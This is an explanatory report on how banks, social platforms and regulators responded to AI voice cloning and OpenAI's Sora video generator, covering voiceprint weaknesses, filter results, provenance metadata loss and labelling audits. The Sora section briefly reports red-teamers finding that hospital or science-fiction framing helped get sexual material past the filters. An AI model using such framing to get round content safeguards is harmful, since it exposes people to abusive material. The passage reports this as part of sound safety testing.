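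In Charles Schwab's *AI Voice Cloning* (2023), Peter Campbell, a director in its financial crimes department, made that point in the firm's defence. He told customers that AI might fool the human ear but that large firms' tools "aren't so easily fooled since they analyze discrete speech markers". He gave no test results. The Waterloo experiments tested this general kind of software and suggest that he was too confident, although nobody outside Schwab can say how its system would have performed.

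Synthetic voices are harder to detect over the phone because compression and background noise remove some of the fine detail that detectors look for. In *The voice fraud threat to banking*, Goldstein and Sattar (2026) wrote that many detectors that do well in the laboratory lose accuracy on everyday calls. Goldstein runs a company that sells fraud analysis to banks, so she has a reason to stress the threat, but less reason to point out that such tools work badly.

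### An old warning

Banks already had warnings from sources other than OpenAI. Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics* reported that in May 2023 Sherrod Brown, who then chaired the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Charles Schwab and TD Bank about the journalists' tests and complained that firms still marketed voice authentication as safe. The committee asked each bank to explain by 18 May how it kept its system secure and what it did with the recordings. By July Brown and his colleagues had compared the replies. They concluded that the banks had no uniform and robust approach and took the matter to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Colleagues Urge CFPB to Protect Consumers from Scams Using AI*.

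The banking industry's own press made a similar point a month before OpenAI's preview. In February 2024, the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2024) described voice as having a reputation as one of the most vulnerable forms of biometric authentication (identity checks based on physical traits, such as fingerprints or faces).

Attentive banks learned little from the announcement except that one more company could clone a voice, and from a shorter sample than most people would have guessed. Several startups already sold voice cloning, as Fortune (2024) noted in its coverage of the preview. The adaptation buffer for this threat had run out before the release delay began, so even a bank that started work on the day of OpenAI's request was late.

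OpenAI's request may still have been useful. OpenAI told banks what to do, while journalists and a senator had asked them to explain themselves. It also had no obvious product to sell by making the request, and it had more authority on what the technology would soon be able to do. The request's usefulness depends on whether any bank behaved differently as a result.

### Dropped, kept and added

Bank of Ireland went ahead with voice authentication after OpenAI's request. In May 2024 it announced that it would spend more than €34 million on new telephone and customer-record systems, including voice biometrics to identify callers. It expected better protection against fraud and shorter waits, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. Banks plan projects of that size long before announcing them, so the decision probably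 predates the request. But the bank could have removed voice biometrics from the plan, and it instead presented them as a security improvement.

Charles Schwab kept its service too. *Schwab voice ID Service*, a page with text from 2014 that was still online in May 2026, invites customers to identify themselves by saying "At Schwab, my voice is my password." By then Schwab had received the Senate's 2023 letter and OpenAI's 2024 public request. Vanguard, one of the world's largest fund managers, was still offering "safe, fast access" by voice in August 2026, and AIB was still inviting customers to enrol.

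American retirement savings are a particularly attractive target because they are large and people seldom check them. *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey*, a 2026 article in PLANADVISER, a trade magazine for pension advisers, named TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower as users of voice-based tools and said such tools were spreading in the industry. TIAA customers can use a voiceprint to speak to a representative, check a balance or transfer money. TIAA told the magazine that it had kept developing the system since 2016 "to stay ahead of emerging threats", including cloned voices, and that trained staff also watch calls for unusual activity.

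In Britain, Halifax still used voice recognition in November 2025, according to a complaint from a customer who was refused it. Halifax belongs to the same group as Lloyds, whose system the Vice journalist had fooled almost three years earlier. The bank told the customer that he was not eligible but would not tell him why. In *DRN-6253088* (2026), the Financial Ombudsman Service sided with the bank, finding that it could reasonably refuse to discuss its security systems with customers.

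That secrecy also makes it hard to count the banks that have stopped using voiceprints. A bank that drops them has little to gain from announcing it, since it would be admitting that a check it once praised was unsafe. The number of firms that visibly still use voiceprints therefore doesn't show how many others have stopped.

In May 2025, Amazon stopped accepting new customers for the call-centre voice check that the Waterloo researchers had attacked, and it set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. But it recommended that customers move to Pindrop, which also authenticates callers by voice. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, fraud consultant Simon Marchand attributed the closure to Amazon's lack of skill and investment. The closure looks more like the end of a weak product than a response to voice cloning.

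Surveys suggest that far more banks worried about voice verification than stopped using it. *BioCatch Survey Report Focuses on New AI-Based Risks and Fraud-Fighting Solutions* (2024) reported that 91% of US banks were reconsidering voice verification for major customers. BioCatch sells a competing method, which recognises customers by how they type and swipe, and a bank can reconsider voice verification for years without dropping it. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* (2025) gave more modest figures from its own poll of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment firms, conducted in March and April 2025, a year after the preview. A third had experienced *deepfake* attacks, which use an AI imitation of a real person's voice or face, and had changed their procedures. Another 47% said they were preparing, and 20% had no formal plan. None of these figures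 gives the share of banks that still accept a voiceprint.

### Altman at the Federal Reserve

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference at the US Federal Reserve that he was terrified to learn that some financial institutions would still accept a voiceprint as authentication for moving a lot of money. "That is a crazy thing to still be doing," he said, because AI had "fully defeated" it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor, who was hosting him, replied, "That might be something we can think about partnering on," according to Associated Press' *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025).

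Altman was right about the facts, as the cases of Schwab, TIAA and Halifax confirm. His claim that voice checks were "fully defeated" is harder to accept, because the Waterloo success rates varied widely between systems, and a check that stops half of all attempts is poor but has not failed completely. Altman also has some interest in the failure of older methods, since he co-founded a company that offers a rival proof of identity using a device that scans people's eyes.

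Altman also argued that withholding Voice Engine could not solve the problem. *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports him saying that the technology existed whether or not OpenAI released it, and that some bad actor would release it because doing so was not very difficult. He said this sixteen months into the delay, when anybody could already buy a voice clone elsewhere. OpenAI still controlled only whether its own product would add to the supply. Today, Elon Musk's company xAI lets customers make a clone from a recording of up to two minutes.

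### One signal among several

Banks and their advisers answer that a voice check should be judged together with the other checks used alongside it. Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that the industry had long known that voice identification could be fooled. He recommended combining it with a PIN or security question, software that looks for signs of a deepfake, and a record of how the customer usually behaves. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank in Minnesota argued for adding such layers instead of abandoning biometrics.

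The strength of this defence depends on how the bank combines the checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thief can get past a customer's PIN in 5% of attempts. The table gives the thief's chance of success with a mediocre voice clone and with an excellent one, assuming that passing one check does not make the thief more likely to pass the other.

| What the bank requires | Clone passes the voice check 40% of the time | Clone passes the voice check 95% of the time |
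|---|---|---|
| Voice alone | 40% | 95% |
| Either voice or PIN | 43% | 95% |
| Both voice and PIN | 2% | 5% |

If a bank requires both a voiceprint and a PIN, a thief with an excellent voice clone still needs the PIN. The voiceprint then adds almost nothing, but it does little harm. If the bank accepts a voice in place of the PIN, the account is only about as safe as the voice check. Both arrangements can fairly be called "layered", so a customer can't tell from that word which one a bank uses.

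Schwab's service has used both. The company introduced it with the promise "No more PINs", but added in smaller print that it might still ask for a PIN for higher-risk transactions. This division is sensible if the bank judges the risks well. A thief who hears only a balance has not yet stolen any money, but a thief who hears recent transactions can use them later to help deceive the customer or another clerk.

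The calculation also overstates the banks' security, because a thief who can pass one check is often more likely to pass another. Someone who has bought a customer's stolen records may have both the answers to the security questions and enough personal detail to sound convincing. A second check helps most when it relies on something the thief cannot get from the same source, such as the customer's phone.

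A more practical argument for keeping voiceprints is that the method they replaced was also weak. Many callers used to prove who they were with a mother's maiden name or a date of birth, which criminals can often find on social media or buy. OpenAI asked banks to phase out voiceprints without saying what should replace them. A bank that went back to the old questions might have made its customers less safe, and the best replacements, such as approving the call in the bank's app, do not suit every customer who relies on the telephone.

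This makes a bank that supplemented its voiceprints harder to judge than one that dropped them. It did not follow OpenAI's request, read literally, but it may have dealt with the danger that prompted the request. Still, we can't confidently credit OpenAI with the change. Nuance, which supplied voice systems to banks, was already recommending in February 2023 that they combine voice with other kinds of evidence, as Biometric Update reported after the Vice journalist's test. American Banker published much the same advice in July 2025, and the executives it quoted were defending an approach that predated the preview.

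### What supervisors told banks

Regulators could have made OpenAI's request mandatory. New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees many banks and insurers, came closest. In October 2024 it sent firms a letter, *Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence and Strategies to Combat Related Risks*, advising them to consider authentication that deepfakes cannot imitate, such as digital certificates and physical security keys, and to avoid authentication by text message, voice or video. The department said the letter imposed no new requirements, so a firm could decide that its other checks were good enough and change nothing.

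A month later FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, alerted banks to a rise in the suspected deepfakes they were reporting. The alert dealt mostly with forged identity documents and photographs used to open accounts, and less with cloned voices used in calls about existing ones. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has warned investors that a fraudster might use a cloned voice to undermine the "voice biometric protections your firm might have in place". But investors can do little about this except decline to enrol in voice authentication.

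The two American documents of late 2024 came after OpenAI's preview, and New York's advice resembles OpenAI's first request quite closely. But by then supervisors had also seen more than eighteen months of press tests, Senate pressure and rising fraud, any of which could have prompted the documents. *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* (Jakimenko, 2026) criticizes the European Union's AI Act for lacking needed rules on identity verification. Bowman's 2025 offer to consider a partnership suggests that the Federal Reserve, too, was at an early stage more than a year after OpenAI had asked banks to act.

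### Where cloned voices do their damage

The fraud figures don't show whether customers have lost much money because banks kept using voiceprints. Goldstein and Sattar report that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024 and that voice fraud in banking rose by roughly 30% in 2025. But a twentyfold rise can start from a very small number, and their definition of voice fraud includes calls to customers from criminals pretending to be the bank, which don't involve voiceprints. They also wrote, in August 2026, that many institutions still regarded deepfake voice fraud as an emerging threat more than a fully operational one. Those institutions may be complacent, or few thieves may have bothered with voiceprints because people are easier to fool.

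The largest known thefts support the second explanation. In one case that Goldstein and Sattar describe, a finance worker transferred $25 million after hearing what seemed to be the company's finance chief. McConvey reported in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (October 2026) that criminals had taken €95 million from Fideuram by AI impersonation, and nothing so far suggests that they had to get past a voiceprint. A bank could have followed all of OpenAI's advice and still lost money in either of these ways. The defence against such thefts is to require staff to confirm large transfers through a second channel, such as a call to a number already on file, but OpenAI's four requests did not include this.

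## Were platforms ready for realistic AI video when Sora came out?

Someone who fakes a riot or a politician's speech wants a large audience, and usually looks for it on social media platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Those platforms had the most to prepare when OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora. They had almost ten months before Sora went on sale, and nearly ten more before the release of Sora 2, which was much more convincing. In October 2025 Washington Post journalists posted a Sora 2 video to eight platforms. Only one told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

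### Preview, leak and release

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, a model that could generate up to a minute of video from a written description. In the announcement, *Sora*, OpenAI admitted that the model made physical mistakes, such as showing a person biting a cookie without leaving a bite mark. It gave access to *red-teamers*, people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and to some artists, designers and film-makers. It said it was showing its work early partly to give the public "a sense of what AI capabilities are on the horizon". OpenAI promised to talk to policymakers, educators and artists, but it made no specific request of the platforms, as it did of banks when it previewed Voice Engine six weeks later.

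In March the *Wall Street Journal* asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether she was comfortable releasing Sora before the American elections in November. She said OpenAI would not release anything it did not "feel confident on" when it came to elections (Hetzner, 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*).

On 26 November, some of the artists testing Sora gave the public access to it through its API. They posted the working access on Hugging Face with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords", complaining that OpenAI controlled everything they made and was using them for publicity (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). People made clips of up to ten seconds until OpenAI cut off access the same day. OpenAI could do this because the artists had leaked access to the model, not the model itself. When Stable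 Diffusion itself leaked in 2022, Stability AI could not cut off access.

Thirteen days later, OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT customers aged 18 or over, except in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. So many people tried to join that OpenAI had to pause new accounts, according to AP's *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024).

### Why it took ten months

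The release came five weeks after the American vote, which fits Murati's remark. But in the same interview she said Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and that the company still had to bring the cost down. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said in October that Sora was delayed because OpenAI had to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and find more computing power.

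The February version of Sora had serious engineering problems. It needed more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip, according to a report in The Information cited by TechCrunch (2024). OpenAI later released a much faster version, Sora Turbo, which limited videos to 20 seconds, and was still working to make the technology affordable. Even without concerns about elections, OpenAI could hardly have offered the February version to millions of subscribers.

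Most of the delay would therefore probably have happened without any worry about misuse. The timing of the safety work also suggests this. Some red-teamers tried a model without safeguards early in 2024, but outside testers did not get the product with its safeguards until September, seven months after the announcement. Whatever the reason for the delay, platforms had ten months to prepare.

### What OpenAI built in the meantime

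OpenAI used the time to add several layers of checks, described in its *Sora System Card* (2024). Software examined each request, including any uploaded picture, and refused those that broke the rules. It rewrote some others, for example to remove the names of public figures. After Sora made a video, other software examined one or two frames from each second and could block the video before the user saw it.

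Red-teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 videos between September and December. They found that setting a request in a hospital or a science-fiction story made it easier to get sexual material, and OpenAI added safeguards against this. It also learnt from more than 300 artists and other early users, who had made over 500,000 requests. The company published results for several filters:

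| What the filter looks for | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and suggestive content | About 200 forbidden examples | Blocked 97.6% |
| Deceptive election content | About 500 machine-written requests | Caught 98.2%; 89% of its alarms were correct |
| Realistic images of children | 1,589 images | Recognised 97.9% |

These are good scores on OpenAI's own tests. The election result is the weakest guide to real use, because a person trying to get round a filter will be more inventive than a program writing test examples. A filter also checks only the video and the request, not how the video is later used. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which is harmless in a film but misleading when somebody posts it as news.

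For that reason, OpenAI added a moving visible watermark and C2PA metadata to each video by default. Its investigators also had an internal search tool for checking whether a clip came from Sora. But the artists had found the watermark a nuisance in their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without it.

When Sora came out in December 2024, OpenAI let only a small group of testers upload a picture or video of a real person and have Sora animate it. This was probably Sora's best protection against deepfakes at the time, because it did not depend on anyone outside OpenAI. The delay worked fairly well as time for OpenAI to finish its own safeguards.

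### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, the day after OpenAI announced Sora, 20 technology companies signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* at the Munich Security Conference. The number of signatories later rose to 27, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X. The accord covered fake images, audio and video of candidates and officials, and false information about how to vote. The companies made eight commitments, including to develop technology against deceptive election content, try to detect it on their platforms, deal with it "appropriately" and tell the public what they were doing.

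Companies agreed only to take "reasonable precautions", as quoted in PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). TribLive noted that they did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes.

Despite its timing, the accord was probably not a response to Sora, since 20 companies do not usually agree on a text overnight. Much of what they promised also predated Sora. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) reported that Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI content. A week earlier, Meta had announced that it would label images from the leading AI tools. Other promises came during Sora's release delay. LinkedIn made one in May 2024 and Google in September, and TikTok said that year that it would use C2PA to label AI video. These companies may have had Sora in mind,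 but the coming elections gave them enough reason to act, and the C2PA standard dates from 2021.

Three months after companies signed the accord in Munich, policymakers and researchers were already complaining that they had seen too little concrete action, according to CyberScoop. The fullest review came a year after the signing, in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) from the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. The review compares the accord's eight commitments with what companies wrote in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, in updates for the accord's website, and in reply to the Brennan Center. About 85% of the companies replied to Warner, but only 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. Across all three sources, companies addressed an average of 66% of their commitments.

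That figure measures how well companies reported, not how well they behaved. The Brennan Center accepted every company's statements as true without checking them. Its appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that about two-thirds of the failing marks went to companies that had sent no report. Some of those companies may have kept their promises anyway, and companies that did report may have earned good marks for work they never did. X, for instance, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but didn't describe anything they had done.

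### AI video and the 2024 elections

The elections that worried Murati passed without the flood of fakes that many people had expected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every case in WIRED magazine's list of AI-made political content from 2024 elections around the world. It found that only half the cases were deceptive, and concluded that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI.

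The most notorious American fake was an audio-only phone call in January 2024 that imitated President Biden. It took 20 minutes to make and cost one dollar, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. Researchers did see deepfakes stirring up hostility between the parties. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of a major election, though it worried about a gradual loss of trust.

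OpenAI was keeping a very good generator off the market, but that can explain at most a little of why there were few convincing fake videos. By October 2024, Runway and Luma were selling generators that TechCrunch thought were in a stronger position than Sora, and people who wanted to deceive voters mostly used simpler methods. WIRED could list only the fakes that somebody had noticed, so it might have missed a very convincing one. The platforms had been lucky in what people chose to post, and their ability to recognise realistic videos wasn't properly tested until a year later.

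### Sora 2 as a second test

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with sound, better physics and an app for sharing the results. The app's main attraction was the "cameo", which let users scan their face and voice and then appear in videos made by friends or strangers. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had kept a similar ability from nearly everyone.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes how the company now blocked videos of real people who had not agreed to appear, refused requests for public figures, and restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people. In OpenAI's own tests, the safeguards stopped between 95% and 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category.

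OpenAI also made the Sora app invitation-only at first, which amounts to a short staged release. But the app had 100,000 downloads on its first day and soon passed a million, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. OpenAI opened the model to developers through an API on 6 October, according to TechInformed. Platforms thus had about a week after the first invitations before other companies could build Sora 2 into their own products.

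Complaints came soon after Sora's release. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in mid-October after his estate objected to disrespectful clips, and it strengthened its checks after the actor Bryan Cranston found that people were copying his face and voice. OpenAI told The Washington Post (2025) that it would block copyrighted characters if their owners asked. It later renamed its cameos feature "characters" after a company called Cameo sued and won, according to iAfrica.

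OpenAI could make these changes within weeks because it controlled the product, but it did not control copies already on other sites. The fact-checking company NewsGuard used a free online tool to remove the visible watermark from a video in about four minutes, as it described in *OpenAI's Sora*. Aaron Rodericks, head of trust and safety at the social network Bluesky, warned that the public was "not ready for a collapse between reality and fakery this drastic", according to HODL FM.

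By December, AI videos from various tools were widespread on social media. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) reported that Fox News had mistaken a fake video for real public anger about food stamps and later removed its article. An unlabelled TikTok video that appeared to show Donald Trump shouting at his cabinet drew more than 3 million views in a few days. Platforms still relied mainly on users to disclose that the videos they posted were fake.

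### How the metadata gets lost

Provenance metadata was supposed to make it unnecessary to rely on people's honesty about how a video was made. The C2PA record attached to the Washington Post's test video included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the record. It cannot stop someone from deleting the record, though journalists and companies often call such records tamperproof. A video without a record may be genuine, edited or fake.

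For a viewer to learn anything, the record has to get through several stages:

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Making the video | The generator attaches a signed record | Some generators attach nothing |
| Saving it | The user downloads the file with the record inside | Screen recording, or saving in the wrong way, makes a copy without it |
| Uploading it | The platform reads the record | The platform looks for a different kind of record, or for none |
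| Showing it | The platform adds a label and keeps the record | It puts the label out of sight, or strips the record from the published copy |
| Reposting it | The next platform reads the record again | Nothing is left to read |

OpenAI itself caused losses at the first two stages. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised C2PA metadata in all Sora videos, but the Sora 2 system card promised it only for OpenAI's own products. The Washington Post found that the version for developers added neither metadata nor a watermark. In OpenAI's own app, the download button preserved the metadata, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it, according to a reporter in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. An online tester, in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, had found the metadata only in videos downloaded without the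 visible watermark.

Platforms also look for different kinds of metadata. Meta marks its AI images with an older type from the news industry. In a test, Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. AI images can therefore go unrecognised even when nobody is trying to deceive, and a person who is trying can remove C2PA data by taking a screenshot, as *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out.

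### What happened when people posted AI videos

Judging by their policies, the platforms looked better prepared. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, that described looking for embedded signals of this kind. Several groups then tested this by posting AI content and checking whether it was labeled.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post journalists confirmed that their Sora 2 clip had C2PA metadata, then posted it with the default settings. Only YouTube added a disclosure, which did not mention AI, and all eight platforms stripped the C2PA metadata. The test used only one video, but it was an easy case because the generator was well known and the metadata was intact when the clip was uploaded.

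Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a bigger test that same month. Its reporters published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Pinterest did best, with 55% labelled correctly, while TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with over 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* also reports that the results depended on the device used for the upload.

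The latest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), covers Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. On 21 September 2026, the researchers used ten popular tools to make pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They checked for labels 24 hours after posting them.

| Test | Material posted | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora 2 video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
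| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 61%, from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

The rows can't be compared directly because the testers used different tools and platforms, so Indicator's own repeat test is better evidence of progress. Labelling clearly improved during 2026, including for OpenAI's material. In March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that Indicator had made with OpenAI's tools. But in September, YouTube and TikTok both missed a video from OpenAI, while Instagram and X caught it. A year earlier, YouTube had been the only platform to notice in the Washington Post's test. Labelling is too erratic for viewers to rely on.

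These tests also overstate how often platforms label AI content, since the testers did nothing to hide where their files came from. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore examined 500 public posts by hand, 400 of them found with search words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". Among those 400 they identified 43 deepfakes, using a broad definition that includes realistic fakes of events. Only 14, about a third, had a label from the platform's system. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the best fakes, but the share labelled is much lower than the 61% in their upload test, perhaps because some people had removed the metadata before posting. The deepfakes they found had a median of 160,000 views.

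A platform could try to recognise AI video without metadata. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and the share of its recent videos with labels then rose sharply. Other tools have done badly. ChatGPT missed 92% of the fake Sora videos in NewsGuard's test. When Indicator looked for detectors from 13 AI companies in August 2026, it found six and fooled five of them.

Labels help people who see them, but on Instagram only about 60% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues counted were visible without opening the post's description. The researchers also cite evidence that labelling some fakes can make people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. A platform that labels one deepfake in three could therefore mislead some viewers about the other two.

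No one seems to have run a comparable upload test when the first Sora came out in December 2024, and Indicator described its October 2025 audit as the first of its kind. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, an audit in June 2025 found labels on about half of the AI posts on TikTok and fewer than a quarter on Instagram, and users had added most of these labels themselves. Platforms were very probably doing no better six months earlier. They were not ready when OpenAI released Sora, and they had needed to be ready even sooner because comparable generators were already on sale.

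There is also no good evidence that Sora's preview made platforms move faster. Most of the measurable improvement came in 2026, after journalists had reported the platforms' failures in tests and as labelling laws in California and the European Union approached or took effect. The delay gave platforms time, but embarrassment over the tests and the prospect of legal duties are more likely to have prompted the changes they eventually made.

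### The end of Sora

Sora's downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025, and by January the app had fallen out of the top 100 in Apple's US App Store. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It wanted to focus its staff and computing power on fewer things, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) reported that the company also dropped plans for video generation in ChatGPT and ended a $1 billion deal with Disney. In July Sam Altman said that Sora would have been a great success and that OpenAI had cut it to free computing power for its coding tools, according to Podcast Alpha's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (2026).

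Sora's app and website closed on 26 April, and the API was due to follow on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A shortage of computing power had helped delay Sora and later helped end it. OpenAI did not list fear of misuse among its reasons for the closure. Videos already copied elsewhere stayed in circulation, and other companies kept selling generators. On 2 December, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram was enforcing AI labels more strictly and putting more of the responsibility on the people who post.

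## What did regulators do about cloned voices and fake video?

When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine on 29 March 2024, one of its four requests was for policies to protect people's voices. Tennessee's governor had signed a law for that purpose eight days earlier. New Hampshire's legislature had passed a rule on AI in political advertising the day before, and in February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had restricted cloned voices in *robocalls*, or automated phone calls. The main measures since 2023 are:

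| Measure | What it requires | In force | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's "deep synthesis" rules | Labels on AI content that could mislead people; consent before altering someone's face or voice | 10 January 2023 | Fraud and impersonation |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | Consent before making a robocall with an AI voice | 8 February 2024 | Telephone scams, then the fake Biden call |
| New Hampshire election law | Disclosure of AI in political advertisements | Passed 28 March 2024 | The fake Biden call |
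| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) impersonation rule | No posing as a business or government agency | 1 April 2024 | A rise in impersonation fraud; work began in 2021 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Permission to imitate a person's voice or likeness | 1 July 2024 | AI imitations of musicians |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No publishing of intimate images without consent, real or fake; platforms must remove them within 48 hours | 19 May 2025; removal duty 19 May 2026 | Sexual deepfakes, including of teenagers |
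| China's labelling measures | Visible labels and hidden metadata; checks by platforms | 1 September 2025 | Misleading AI content online |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Labels on deepfakes; machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026; marks from older systems 2 December 2026 | A general AI law proposed in 2021 |
| EU ban on "nudification" | No AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 | Images made with the chatbot Grok |
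| US NO FAKES bill | Permission to imitate anyone's voice or likeness | Not passed | AI imitations of musicians and actors |

### The 1991 law behind the FCC's ruling

In January 2024 thousands of people in New Hampshire got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to "save your vote" and stay home from the Democratic primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, paid for the calls. The man who made the recording used a tool from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and put the price at $150, according to GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you*. PolitiFact's figure of $1 was presumably the cost of the software alone. The press was reporting the fake by 22 January, and the FCC's ruling took effect 17 days later.

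The FCC could move this fast because it did not need a new law. Since 1991 the Telephone Consumer Protection Act has restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. Congress never defined "artificial". The FCC reasoned in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words, so the old restrictions apply to it. It issued this as a *declaratory ruling*, in which an agency states how an existing law applies. The ruling created no new offence, so it could take effect on the day of release.

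They also had precedents. In 2020 the FCC had applied the same law to calls in which a live employee chooses recorded clips to play, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had described AI-generated voices as a kind of artificial voice. No one who commented to the FCC opposed the conclusion.

The FCC had started work on voice cloning before the fake Biden call. It opened an inquiry in November 2023 and wrote at the time that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law. On 16 January 2024, several days before the calls went out, 26 state attorneys general urged the FCC to confirm this. FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel announced a proposal to do so on 31 January, as Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA* recorded, and the commissioners adopted it two days later. The Biden call probably affected the timing of the ruling more than its content.

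Robocalls that use AI voices are legal but subject to the same restrictions as other recorded calls, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). A pharmacy may use an AI voice for reminder calls if it identifies itself and the customers have agreed to such calls. The FCC's press release therefore slightly overstated the ruling when it announced that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal. The ruling changed little for a criminal who imitates someone's grandchild, because fraud was already a crime. It mainly increased the number of people who could pursue him: the FCC can fine violators, victims can claim compensation, and state attorneys general can sue.

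The FTC, which protects consumers, took longer to use its existing powers. It needed more than two years to write its impersonation rule, which covered people posing as a company or government agency but not as a private individual. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to individuals, partly because of AI imitations. It also ran the Voice Cloning Challenge, a contest for ways to protect consumers from cloned voices. Entries had just closed when the FCC issued its ruling.

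### Why NO FAKES stalled

No federal agency could give Americans a general right over their own voices by reinterpreting an old law. Tennessee created such a right for its residents through the ELVIS Act, which the governor proposed in January 2024 and signed about ten weeks later, in March. The music industry, a large employer in the state, had asked for the law. Congress has been discussing an equivalent bill, the NO FAKES Act, since a group of senators published a draft in October 2023. The senators formally introduced it in 2024, and Ripon Advance's *Updated NO FAKES Act proposed by Salazar, Blackburn* (2026) records a second attempt in April 2025. A revised version followed on 20 May 2026.

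The bill would make a person's voice and visual likeness a form of intellectual property, which others could use only with permission. It would prohibit distributing unauthorised deepfakes and selling tools designed mainly to make them, with exceptions for parody, news and documentaries. People could demand the removal of fakes of themselves, and whoever posted a fake could object to a demand they thought was mistaken. A platform that made no good-faith effort to remove fakes could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

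The main dispute is over how platforms would respond to that penalty. NetChoice, an industry group, argued that the bill would encourage them to take down lawful material. Suppose a platform is 90% sure that a clip is legal parody, and it would owe the maximum if it were wrong. Leaving the clip up then has an expected cost of $75,000, while removing it costs almost nothing. The protection for good-faith efforts should reduce the expected cost, but nobody can say by how much until courts interpret it. The industry is divided, since TikTok and YouTube support the bill. So does the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which gathered more than 16,000 signatures for it.

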